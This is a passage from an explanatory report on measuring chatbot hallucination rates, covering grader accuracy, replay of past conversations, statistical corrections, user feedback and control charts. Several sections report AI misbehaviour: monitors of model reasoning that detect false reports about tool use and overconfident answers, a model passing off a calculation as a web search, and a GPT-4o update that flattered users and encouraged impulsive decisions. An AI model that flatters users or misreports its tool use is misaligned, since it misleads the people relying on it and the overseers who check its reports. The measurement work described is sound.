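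The 75% agreement is also hard to reconcile with the error rates. The grader marked at most about 13% of any model's claims as wrong, so in a random sample of those claims, it could have rejected at most about 13% that people accepted. The other 12 or more percentage points of disagreement would have to be claims that people rejected and the grader accepted, which is the opposite of the pattern OpenAI described. The tested claims probably included a higher share of suspected errors than ordinary traffic does. If people and the grader each marked half of the tested claims as wrong, kappa would be 0.50, and if each marked a quarter, it would be 0.33.

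The comparisons between models are probably more reliable than the absolute rates, since the same grader judged every model. But they still depend on the grader making similar mistakes for each one.

### Which later rates are comparable

OpenAI repeated the exercise in December 2025, again using representative ChatGPT prompts, a grader with web access, and the same two measures. It concluded that GPT-5.2 Thinking was on par with its predecessors or slightly better. OpenAI published the overall rates as charts. The website Aigazine gives the figures as 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking.

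If those figures are right, the claim-level rate for GPT-5 Thinking fell from 4.5% in August to 1.1% in December, while its share of responses with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. A change in the prompts or the grader is a more likely reason than the model improving on one measure and worsening on the other. For example, if the grader had begun to split answers into many more claims, the claim-level rate would fall even if the grader found the same errors. The December figures can be compared with each other, but not with those from August.

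On the same day, OpenAI's launch announcement presented the new model more favourably. With search, 93.9% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers had no errors, compared with 91.2% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, so answers with errors were about 30% less common. Without search, the figures were almost the same, at 88.0% and 87.3%. OpenAI ran the models at their maximum reasoning effort and noted that the models used to detect errors may make mistakes themselves.

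In the December card, OpenAI also reported that deception in production traffic fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.1 Thinking to 1.6% with GPT-5.2 Thinking. These figures aren't hallucination rates, because they cover false reports about tools and answers that sound more confident than the model's own reasoning, as well as invented facts and citations. They came from monitors that read this reasoning, so they are weak evidence about honest mistakes.

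In 2026 OpenAI moved its published factuality tests to harder prompts.

| Published | Prompts | Errors counted in a response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Representative ChatGPT traffic | Major | gpt-5-thinking 4.8%, o3 22.0% |
| December 2025 | Representative ChatGPT traffic | Major | GPT-5.2 Thinking on par with its predecessors or slightly better |
| April 2026 | Conversations in which users had reported errors | Any | GPT-5.5 had errors 3% less often than GPT-5.4 |
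| August 2026 | Factual, high-stakes and user-reported prompts | Any | GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates about 60% below GPT-5.5 Instant's |
| September 2026 | Conversations in which users had reported errors | Any | GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol |

Readers can compare the models within each row, but they cannot soundly combine the rows into one trend. OpenAI also warns that the harder tests do not measure rates in production, so an insurer cannot use them to find out how often a current model errs on ordinary questions.

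### Replaying past conversations with a new model

An operator can get closer to an answer by testing a new model on the operator's own past traffic before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the company's first pilot of this method for a release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in full.

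To forecast how often a new model will misbehave, developers draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. They delete everything after each sampled message and have the new model write the next reply. A grader labels each reply for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After the release, the same grader labels real traffic to check the forecast.

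Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after software had removed account details and identifying information. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts describe only a selected part of ChatGPT's traffic.

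OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used replay to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment and lying about tools. It measured error by dividing the larger of the predicted and actual rates by the smaller. The median error was 1.5 times, equivalent to predicting 10 when the truth is 15. Among behaviours whose real rate changed by at least 1.5 times, replay correctly predicted a rise or fall in 84% of cases.

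Overall, though, the replay forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same. They did better only where rates had changed substantially, and an operator can't know in advance which ones will. In the worst forecast, Williams and colleagues predicted that the model would pass off a calculation as a web search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

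To find out why the forecasts were wrong, researchers replayed GPT-5.4's production conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the results with its original behavior. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference had to come from the simulation. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked mattered less.

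The insurer could do the same before it switches models. It would send 600 recent questions to the new model and have reviewers label the old and new answers without knowing which is which. Each question needs the policy documents as they stood when the customer asked it. If the new model were given a corrected policy that the old one never had, the insurer would credit the model with an improvement that came from the correction. Rerunning some questions through the old model would reveal faults in the test set-up.

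Removing private details can distort the labels. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports replay results suggesting that GPT-5.5 invented facts more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI warned that removing these details may cause false flags in this category, possibly at different rates for the two models, and said it would investigate.

OpenAI did not explain how this would happen, but it could happen with an insurer's data. Suppose a customer wrote that a pipe burst on March 3, and the software deleted the date. A model calculating the deadline might make up a plausible date, which the grader would mark as invented. Another model might ask for the date and pass. The first model's weakness is real, but it would seldom appear in production, where the customer's date is present. Instead of deleting dates, the insurer could shift all those in a conversation by the same number of days,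 so that the deadlines still work.

The "fabricated facts" category in these studies is also much narrower than hallucination. Williams and colleagues put its production rate for GPT-5.2 at about 268 per 100,000 replies (0.27%), far below the share of responses with major factual errors in the December charts. They class it as a deceptive behaviour, and the grader for those behaviours reads the model's reasoning as well as its reply, so a sincere misreading of a policy would probably not count.

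### Correcting a grader's error rate

An automatic check can label all 200,000 of the insurer's monthly answers, but the share it flags is not the hallucination rate. If *p* is the true rate, then

flag rate = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

*p* = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

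The insurer's check has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and it flags 6.5% of answers. The formula gives (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.75 = 0.02, which is the correct rate of 2%.

The result depends heavily on the specificity, because most flags are false alarms and a small error in estimating their number causes a large error in the estimated hallucination rate. With the same number of flags, a specificity of 94% gives a rate of 0.005 / 0.74, or about 0.7%. At 96% the rate is 3.3%, and at 93% it is negative, which is impossible. An error in the sensitivity matters much less. If it is 70% instead of 80%, the estimate rises only to 2.3%.

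The same weakness affects published rates. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's grader flagged 90% of wrong claims and 3% of correct ones. The corrected claim-level rates would then be 1.7% for gpt-5-thinking and 11.1% for o3, instead of the published 4.5% and 12.7%. The ranking would stay the same, but gpt-5-thinking's rate would be 85% lower than o3's instead of 65% lower.

The insurer also has to estimate the specificity from a limited number of labels. If its staff measured it on 600 sound answers, the 95% margin would be about ±1.7 percentage points, which would add ±2.3 points to the corrected rate. If they instead read 600 random answers and ignored the check, the margin would be ±1.1 points. This helps explain why Choi and colleagues found that correcting a judge for its mistakes seldom reduced the number of human labels needed.

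An old measurement of specificity can also make the estimated hallucination rate badly wrong. If specificity fell to 90% after a storm, the check would flag 11.4% of answers. With the old figure of 95%, the formula would give a hallucination rate of 8.5%, although the true rate was still 2%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends publishing the corrected rate with an interval that covers the uncertainty from both the limited number of answers the model judged and the limited number of human labels used to measure its accuracy as a judge. If the interval leaves out the uncertainty from the human labels, a rate based on 200,000 automatic verdicts looks far more precise than it is.

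### Prediction-powered inference

In *Prediction-powered inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues combine many machine labels with a few human ones in a different way. There is no need to know the check's sensitivity or specificity. The operator starts with the machine's rate over all the traffic, then adds the average difference between the human and machine labels in a random sample:

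estimate = machine rate over all answers + average of (human label − machine label).

Each label is 1 for hallucinated and 0 for sound. Suppose the insurer's staff read 600 randomly chosen answers. They find two hallucinations that the check missed and 29 false alarms, and agree with the check on the rest. Their labels are therefore lower than the check's by an average of (29 − 2) / 600, or 4.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from the check's 6.5% flag rate gives an estimated hallucination rate of 2.0%.

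If the human labels are right and the sample is random, the estimate has no systematic error, however bad the check is. But its precision depends on how often people and the check disagree. The insurer's check raises so many false alarms that correcting for them adds more noise than the machine labels remove. The standard error would be about 0.92 percentage points, compared with 0.57 if the staff ignored the check and counted hallucinations in the same 600 answers.

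A later version of the method gives the machine labels less weight when they are poor. With the best weight, here about a quarter, the insurer's standard error would be 0.52 points. This matches the modest saving calculated earlier, when the insurer needed about 490 random reviews instead of 600. Reviewing a larger share of the flagged answers would still help more.

Prediction-powered inference helps much more when the grader is accurate. If the grader had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%, even the unweighted version would reduce the standard error to 0.34 points with 600 random reviews. Operators should therefore measure a grader's accuracy on their own traffic before deciding that it will save reviewers' time.

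### When the human labels are wrong

All of these corrections adjust results from automatic labels towards the human labels. If the true hallucination rate is 2% and reviewers miss a quarter of the hallucinations but make no other mistakes, prediction-powered inference will give an estimate of 1.5%. More reviews will narrow the interval around 1.5% without correcting the error. A hallucination that the automatic check finds but the reviewer misses will count as a false alarm, so a check that catches these hallucinations will appear less accurate than one that misses them.

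This worry is realistic, given what OpenAI found when it inspected disagreements with its GPT-5 grader. A model can look up every claim, while a person checking facts on the web may tire, stop at the first page that seems to agree, or not know that a figure is out of date.

Automatic graders also make mistakes that people can spot quickly. GPT-5.5 scored worse than its predecessor on a test for hateful content, and OpenAI traced this to requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow. So when a person and an automatic grader disagree, neither should be assumed correct.

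When the automatic check and the human reviewer disagree, the insurer can have both quote the policy passage behind their judgment. An adjudicator then reads both without knowing which came from software. This should usually settle whether a deadline is 30 or 60 days, but it may not settle what a vague exclusion covers, which two lawyers might also disagree about.

Adjudicators should also check a random sample of the answers on which people and the grader agreed, because both can be wrong. Suppose they agree on 75 of 100 claims, and inspectors find that the grader was right about 15 of the other 25. If both were wrong about five of the 75, the grader was right about 85 claims, but inspecting only the disagreements would put the figure at 90. Medical researchers call this practice discrepant analysis, and they have long known that it makes a new test look more accurate than it is. OpenAI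 described inspecting only the disagreements, so its conclusion about its grader has this weakness.

Comparing the marks of two independent reviewers can give a rough estimate of how many hallucinations both missed. In the earlier example with 300 random answers, each reviewer marked six as hallucinated, and three of these were the same. If all the marks are right, the second reviewer found half of the six hallucinations the first one found. If the second reviewer also found half of all the hallucinations in the sample, there are about 12. The two reviewers found nine between them, so both missed about three. The true number is probably higher, because some hallucinations are hard for anyone to spot, especially those that repeat an outdated document both reviewers trust.

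## What thumbs-down, regeneration and other user feedback reveal

Customers can catch errors that reviewers and software miss. If the assistant, the automatic check and the reviewer all rely on last year's policy, a customer who has the new one can see that "60 days" is wrong. Customers also read far more answers than any team of reviewers could. Their feedback is therefore good for finding particular hallucinations, but it doesn't reliably measure how common they are.

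Explicit feedback is a judgement the user chooses to give, such as a thumbs-down, a star rating or an error report. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the operator interprets as a judgement, such as asking for a new answer (regeneration), rewording a question or editing a draft before sending it.

### Other explanations for each signal

| Signal | What it can mean besides "this is false" |
|---|---|
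| Thumbs-down | The answer is true but unwelcome, or it is too long, too slow or in the wrong language |
| Error report | The customer is mistaken, or is really complaining about the policy |
| Regeneration | The customer wants a shorter answer or a different tone |
| Rewording | The first question was unclear, or the customer has thought of a new one |
| Edit to a draft letter | The member of staff prefers other wording |
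| Silence | The customer trusts the answer, does not care, or has given up and left |

A thumbs-down is especially hard to interpret when the truth is bad news. Suppose a customer reports a leak after 45 days and asks whether the claim is still valid. The deadline was 30 days, so the correct answer is no, but the customer may well give that answer a thumbs-down and might give an incorrect yes a thumbs-up.

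An edit that changes a fact is better evidence of a hallucination than one that changes only the wording. If a claims handler changes "60 days" to "30 days" in a draft letter, the insurer should review the edit, but it can ignore a change from "You have" to "Please note that you have". Software can pick out edits that alter a number, a date, a name or the word "not", but a person still has to check which version was right.

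### Why the thumbs-down rate barely moves

It is tempting to put the thumbs-down rate on a dashboard and treat a fall as proof that the assistant has become more accurate. That reasoning depends on three premises:

1. Users notice a steady share of the hallucinations they receive.
2. Users who notice a hallucination report it at a steady rate.
3. Users report everything else they dislike at a steady rate.

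Even if all three are true, the effect is small. If *h* is the share of answers that are hallucinated, *a* is the share of those that get a thumbs-down, and *b* is the share of sound answers that get one, then

thumbs-down rate = *h* × *a* + (1 − *h*) × *b*.

Suppose 10% of the insurer's customers who receive a hallucinated answer notice the error, and a quarter of those press thumbs-down. Suppose also that 0.5% of all answers get a thumbs-down for other reasons. Then *a* is about 3% and *b* is 0.5%. The table shows what happens in a month if the hallucination rate doubles.

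| | 2% hallucinated | 4% hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down on sound answers | 980 | 960 |
| Thumbs-down on hallucinated answers | 120 | 240 |
| Total | 1,100 | 1,200 |
| Thumbs-down rate | 0.55% | 0.60% |

The insurer sends out 4,000 more hallucinated answers and gets 100 more thumbs-downs. That increase is about twice the typical random difference between two months, so a careful analyst might just notice it if nothing else changed. But if a slow website raised the thumbs-down rate for sound answers from 0.50% to 0.55%, the overall rate would also rise to 0.60%, with no new hallucinations.

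The insurer could try to estimate the hallucination rate from the thumbs-down rate with the Rogan–Gladen formula, treating the thumbs-down button as a check with a sensitivity of 3% and a specificity of 99.5%. A thumbs-down rate of 0.55% then gives the correct hallucination rate of 2%. If the true specificity were 99.45%, the formula would give a hallucination rate of zero. No insurer could measure the specificity precisely enough to make this work.

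### Errors that users do not notice

The first premise is the weakest, because a hallucination looks like any other statement of fact. Suppose the insurer switches to a model that writes more persuasively but is no more accurate. Customers now notice 5% of hallucinated answers instead of 10%, so *a* falls from about 3% to 1.75%. The thumbs-down rate falls from 0.55% to 0.525%, which the dashboard shows as a small improvement, although the insurer still sends 4,000 hallucinated answers a month. If the new model hallucinated twice as often as the old one, the rate would be 0.55% again, and the dashboard would show no change.

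Some evidence suggests that people rate answers well when they have not fully noticed the errors in them. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) asked college students to report on their ChatGPT conversations over two weeks. Each report paired the conversation with the student's purpose, an account of how it went, and a rating from 1 to 5. The researchers analysed 194 reports from 25 students. Conversations in which ChatGPT had misunderstood the request averaged 2.80, while those with factual errors or hallucinations averaged 3.57. The researchers think the second rating was higher because some students only partly detected the errors. One student rated a conversation 4 out of 5 and noted that about 10% of it was inaccurate.

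Only seven conversations were in the factual error group, so its average is rough. The group also includes only conversations where a student at least partly noticed the error. Conversations with completely unnoticed errors would be counted among those with no observed failure, which had an average rating of 4.54.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to classify more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with signs that Claude had led the user to believe something false got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice got a much lower share, and many of those users expressed regret. This fits the idea that people mark down a bad answer once they discover it was bad.

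However, this evidence is indirect. Users chose which conversations to rate, the software sometimes misclassified them, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. The false beliefs also included some, such as conspiracy theories, that people may like having confirmed more than they would like being given a wrong deadline for water damage.

Users may also rate an answer before they find out it is wrong. Jake Moffatt, for example, learned that Air Canada's chatbot was wrong only when he tried to get the refund. If the answer had had feedback buttons under it, he would probably have clicked nothing or given it a thumbs-up.

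Asking users more questions does not solve this. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) developed a ten-item questionnaire about how accurate, well sourced and coherent a model's answers seem. They tested it with 193 people, who took about four minutes each time. Participants' answers to the questionnaire were consistent with one another, but the researchers did not check whether the models' statements were true. They stress that the scale measures perceived reliability and that nobody has yet compared it with an objective measure of hallucination. The insurer could use it to find out whether customers trust the assistant, but customers may trust an assistant that is often wrong.

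### Errors that users notice but do not report

Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel built an assistant for the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a hospital in Brussels, that uses patients' records to answer questions. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians could give each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choose a reason from a list and add a comment. They rated 47 of 815 answers (5.8%), 25 with a thumbs-up and 22 with a thumbs-down.

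The hospital then opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. The assistant had 1,028 users and 14,910 conversations between May 8 and October 13, 2025. Users rated less than 1% of the answers, leaving 190 ratings, 90 positive and 100 negative.

The thumbs-down rate fell from 2.7% of answers in the pilot to about 0.5%. Griot and colleagues attribute the drop to the people giving the feedback, although on a dashboard it would look like a fivefold improvement. The pilot physicians were volunteers, and people tend to behave differently when they know someone is studying them.

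The researchers also suggest why even the volunteers left 94% of answers unrated. Clinicians on a busy ward have little time, and the software let them carry on without rating anything. They had no incentive to rate an answer that was merely good enough. Choosing a reason for a rating took another click, and adding a comment meant typing. All of this would apply to the insurer's customers, who also have no professional duty to help improve the assistant.

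In the full list of the pilot's feedback, the ratings matched the errors only loosely. Physicians chose "hallucination" as the reason only once, for a statement that doctors were considering palliative care. The physician added that the statement was true, but no note in the record mentioned it, so it is still a hallucination by the broad definition. Another physician gave a thumbs-down without a reason, then described several mistakes in how the assistant had worked out a patient's bleeding risk. A third gave a thumbs-up to an answer but complained that it had misreported an eye operation. Someone also classed the omission of a family doctor as a factual error.

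If the hospital had counted only answers labelled "hallucination", it would have found one and missed the answers about the bleeding score and the eye operation. Griot and colleagues conclude that ratings are not enough to supervise such a system, and suggest also sampling conversations systematically or having other models look for unsafe answers. A random audit sample can include bad answers that no user reported.

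### Complaints about other things

The third premise, that users report other faults at a steady rate, fails whenever those faults change. Sharma and colleagues point out that complaints about basic failures may become rarer as models improve. Other kinds of conversation would then make up a larger share of rated conversations, even if they were no more common in traffic overall.

Studies of implicit feedback show how common these other complaints are. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) sorted negative feedback from two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS, into four types: rewording a request, saying that the answer was wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something that was missing. In one example, a user asks the model to label the vertical axis of a chart. The request implies that the first chart was not quite good enough,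 but not that anything in it was false.

The amount of feedback researchers find depends heavily on what they count. Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the users' 34 second messages. *WildFeedback* (2024) used GPT-4 to look for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction and found them in about 12.8% of 148,715 WildChat conversations with more than one exchange. If an insurer changed its definition of a correction, its measured correction rate could easily rise or fall severalfold even if its assistant stayed the same.

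Software also has trouble recognising feedback. When Liu, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o-mini label whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged actually contained any. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and current ones would probably do better. People do not fully agree on these labels either. Agreement between two of the researchers, measured by kappa, was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on which type it was.

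Even a clear correction may apply only to the person who made it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They had a model decide which pieces of negative feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it accepted 47.9%. A human annotator reviewed 165 of the model's decisions and agreed with 86%.

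Long conversations are another possible warning sign. In the study by Ojewale and colleagues, students reported failures in 30% of conversations with at least one follow-up, compared with 12% of those with a single question. About 36 of the 45 failures involved a follow-up. But about 83 of the 119 conversations with a follow-up had not failed, and most of the failures were not hallucinations. The insurer might give an answer a higher chance of review if it is followed by another question, but it would be a mistake to count the follow-up as an error.

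Praise can also be misleading. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. They read some of these requests and found users praising the model for answering ones it should have refused.

App reviews contain more detailed complaints, but they have the same problem. In *My AI is Lying to Me*, Massenon, Gambo and colleagues (2025) collected about 3 million reviews from 2022 to 2024 of 90 apps that use AI. They narrowed these to about 350,000 by searching for words about AI, then to about 20,000 by searching for phrases such as "made up" and "makes no sense". They read 1,000 of the remaining reviews and confirmed that 350 reported a hallucination, by their definition.

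The paper puts the prevalence at about 1.75%, or 350 out of 20,000 reviews, which assumes that none of the 19,000 unread reviews reported a hallucination. It describes the 1,000 reviews that were read both as the ones its software ranked highest and as a random sample from each category of app. If they were random, the result would imply about 7,000 reports, or 35%, but if they were the highest ranked, 350 is only a minimum. The figure is not a hallucination rate in either case, because nobody knows how many answers the reviewers received or how many errors they missed.

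The study is more useful as a description of what people complain about. Of the confirmed reports, 38% were about factually incorrect statements, 15% about invented information and 25% about nonsensical or irrelevant output. The categories also included AI-drawn characters with three hands and assistants that repeated the same word endlessly, so when a customer writes that the assistant is "lying", the insurer still has to find out what happened.

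### What user reports do well

A thumbs-down is quite useful for finding individual errors. About 120 of the insurer's 1,100 thumbs-downs a month are on hallucinated answers, or one in nine. That rate is lower than the one in four among answers flagged by the automatic check, but much higher than the one in 50 in a random sample. Reading all 1,100 answers would take about 73 hours. The insurer would also find some errors the automatic check had missed, especially those that come from outdated documents.

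Users' comments can contain information that a model does not have. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this by making four flawed versions of each of 500 good answers to difficult questions. They reversed cause and effect, removed an essential detail, swapped a name, or reversed a condition. They then asked models to improve the answers, with or without a simulated user's comment about the error. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with the comment and 86.3% without it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fixed 77.9% and 42.7%, respectively.

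The researchers also found that software used to decide which complaints are valid can miss valid ones. In 205 cases, Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the planted error only when it had the comment. When a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two versions, it preferred the corrected one in 55% of these cases. An insurer that dismissed every complaint its automatic judge did not support could therefore lose some of the most valuable ones. However, the simulated users were always right about the error, and real customers are sometimes wrong, so a person should check disputed complaints against the policy.

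Developers can also use reported errors to test new models. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had marked as wrong, and found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct. Its responses contained an error only 3% less often, which OpenAI explains by saying that GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per response.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the older model made ten claims per answer and 10% of them were wrong. If errors were independent, 65% of its answers would contain at least one. Now suppose the newer model's error rate was 23% lower, so 7.7% of its claims were wrong. If it also made ten claims per answer, 55% of its answers would contain an error, about 15% fewer than before. But if it made about 12.5 claims per answer, 63% would, only 3% fewer than before. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether customers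 wanted the extra claims.

OpenAI reported two measures for GPT-6 Astra: whether the new response contained any error, and whether it repeated the specific error the user had reported. Astra made fewer errors overall than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported ones. The improvement was greatest at settings where the model answers quickly, with little reasoning. The second measure suits a smaller operator because it takes so little work. If a customer reported the 60-day deadline last spring, the insurer only has to ask the question again and check whether the answer still gives 60 days.

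OpenAI warns that these conversations do not give production error rates. They also leave out errors that users did not notice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) partly makes up for this by adding two other sets of questions, one drawn from conversations with many factual claims and one from difficult medical, legal and financial questions.

A new model also has an advantage on questions that an operator chose because an old model got them wrong. If the insurer collected 100 such questions and asked the old assistant again, the assistant might get 40 right because its answers vary. A new assistant that also gets 40 right is no better, although it seems to have fixed 40 errors. The insurer should therefore retest the old assistant on the same questions it gives the new one. The set will still contain the old assistant's weak points and none that are peculiar to the new one, so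 the insurer also needs to test the new assistant on ordinary questions.

### What happens when a model learns from approval

Feedback becomes riskier when developers use it to train a model, because the model can learn to please users instead of answering correctly. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT.

Developers often train models by scoring several of their responses with a set of reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users or agree with them whatever the facts). The updated model endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and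 encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's tests before the release had not caught the problem. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and a small group of users in an experiment seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It finished releasing the update on April 25. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's instructions that night. The next day, it began fully reverting to the previous version.

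The thumbs data was one of several changes OpenAI made at once, and the company's early assessment was that each may have contributed. OpenAI says user feedback can favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also decided that problems such as hallucination and deception could now block a release, even if users in an experiment liked the model.

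Implicit signals can have similar effects. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) tested chatbots designed to favor messages likely to get a reply or lead to a long conversation. They tended to produce more controversial or unfriendly messages. The researchers suggest these messages may have provoked users into responding once more.

Careful training may limit the damage. Anthropic trained a preference model, which scores responses during training, to favour helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested it with 360 prompts that invited Claude to confirm a doubtful belief or make a personal decision for the user. Choosing the responses that the preference model scored highest barely changed the share that did either, whereas relying on thumbs-up ratings alone might have increased it.

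Even if the insurer never trains a model, it could make the same mistake by choosing its assistant's instructions based on which version gets more thumbs-up. This might favor a version that tells late claimants they will probably be fine.

### Better ways to ask for feedback

The simplest improvement is to ask for a reason after a thumbs-down. The choices should be in words customers would use, such as "The information is wrong", "This isn't what I asked" and "I'm unhappy with the rule". Suppose half of the 120 customers who mark down a hallucinated answer choose the first option, and so do 5% of the other 980 who give a thumbs-down. The insurer would get about 109 reports of wrong information, of which 60 would be correct. Staff could read them all in about seven hours. They would miss the other 60 hallucinated answers, so they should also read some of the remaining thumbs-downs if they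 have time.

The insurer can then ask the customer to tap the sentence that is wrong. If an answer about a burst pipe makes five claims, a reviewer can start with the one the customer tapped. A box for the correct information could help even more. If three customers write that their policy gives them 30 days, the insurer has good reason to check its document store for an old policy. Each question should be optional, because extra steps discourage people from reporting anything.

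To hear from people who don't usually give feedback, the insurer can survey randomly chosen customers. If it asked for feedback on 4,000 answers a month and 30% of customers replied, it would get 1,200 replies. These would give a fairer picture of satisfaction than volunteered ratings, although the people who reply may still differ from those who don't. They would reveal very little about hallucinations, because only about 24 of the 1,200 answers would contain one. If customers notice 10% of these, only two or three would mention a hallucination.

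It would probably be better to ask some customers again a few weeks later whether their claim went as the assistant said it would. By then, a customer who relied on the wrong deadline is likely to know. The insurer could also have staff check the answers these customers received, to see how many hallucinations customers fail to notice.

To compare two versions of its assistant, the insurer should assign customers to them at random during the same period. Storms, price rises and slow websites then affect both groups about equally, which solves most of the problem with the third premise. The experiment does not help with the first, because customers may notice fewer errors in the more persuasive version. OpenAI's experiment with GPT-4o failed in a similar way because it measured whether users liked the model.

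Thumbs-downs also make such an experiment very slow. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.55% and 0.60% at the usual 5% significance level, the insurer would need about 360,000 answers from each version, which is more than three and a half months of all its traffic. If reviewers instead read random answers from both versions without knowing which was which, they could detect the underlying difference between 2% and 4% with about 1,140 answers from each. Reading both sets would take about 150 hours at four minutes an answer.

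## Turning the signals into alarms and corrections

Audit samples, automatic checks and user reports produce numbers that vary from week to week. The insurer has to decide which rises are too large to be due to chance. It can trace a rise to its cause only if it kept the right records beforehand.

### What to record about each answer

If a customer complains in June about an answer from April, staff need a record from that time. The insurer may have changed the model, its instructions and the policy documents since then, so asking the question again may produce a different answer.

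| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Time, conversation and customer | Reading the earlier messages and contacting the customer |
| Model version and settings | Comparing answers before and after a model change |
| Prompt version (the insurer's standing instructions to the model) | Finding errors that began with a new instruction |
| Retrieved passages, with document versions | Separating bad documents from bad reading |
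| Tool results, such as a reply from the claims database | Checking figures and reported actions |
| The answer and its citations | Knowing exactly what the customer read |
| Flags and feedback, with the versions of the check and the buttons | Noticing when the measurement itself changed |
| The reviewer's decision, reasons and rubric version | Comparing labels from different months |

If an answer wrongly gave a 60-day deadline and the log shows that the assistant received last year's policy, the document store is at fault. If the assistant received only the current policy, the model misread it or relied on what it learned in training.

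These records are often stored in different systems. In a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging as a barrier to monitoring AI systems. The insurer can give each request an identifier and attach it to every record of that request, including a reviewer's decision made weeks later.

A detailed log is also a privacy risk, because times and activities can identify a customer even without a name. The insurer should limit who can read the log and eventually delete it, but not too soon, because an error can take months to be acknowledged. Air Canada, for example, conceded its chatbot's error about three months after Jake Moffatt received the answer.

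### A control chart for the weekly error rate

A control chart plots a rate over time, with a limit that chance alone will seldom push it past. If *p* is the usual rate and reviewers read *n* random answers a week, the standard deviation of the weekly result is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the usual upper limit is

*p* + 3√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Suppose the insurer's reviewers read 400 random answers a week, which takes about 27 hours. With a baseline of 2%, the standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points and the limit is 4.1%, or 16.4 answers. Reviewers normally find about eight hallucinated answers a week, and 17 or more raise an alarm. If the hallucination rate is still 2%, a false alarm occurs about once in 300 weeks.

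The chart is much worse at detecting real problems. If the hallucination rate doubles to 4%, reviewers will find an average of 16 hallucinated answers a week, one short of the alarm threshold, and no alarm will sound in about 57% of weeks. On average the alarm comes in the third week, and each week of delay means roughly 900 extra hallucinated answers.

The lower limit would be below zero, so the chart has none. A week with no errors still deserves attention, since at a 2% rate it would happen by chance only about once in 3,000 weeks. The assistant may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading carefully.

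One week of data is too little to set the baseline. With twelve weeks of reviews, or 4,800 answers, the insurer could estimate it to within about 0.4 percentage points. If the insurer had set the chart for a 2% rate and the true rate were 2.4%, false alarms would occur about once a year instead of once every six years.

### Adding up small excesses

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, carries evidence over from one week to the next. Each week the insurer takes the number of hallucinated answers, subtracts a reference value, and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero:

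*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − 12),

where *x*ₜ is the number found in week *t*. The reference value of 12 is halfway between the 8 expected at a 2% rate and the 16 expected at 4%. In this example, the alarm sounds when the total reaches 5.

Suppose the rate doubles, and reviewers find 14 hallucinated answers in the first week and 15 in the second. Both counts are below the control chart's threshold of 17, so it doesn't raise an alarm. The running total rises to 2 in the first week and 5 in the second, which does raise an alarm.

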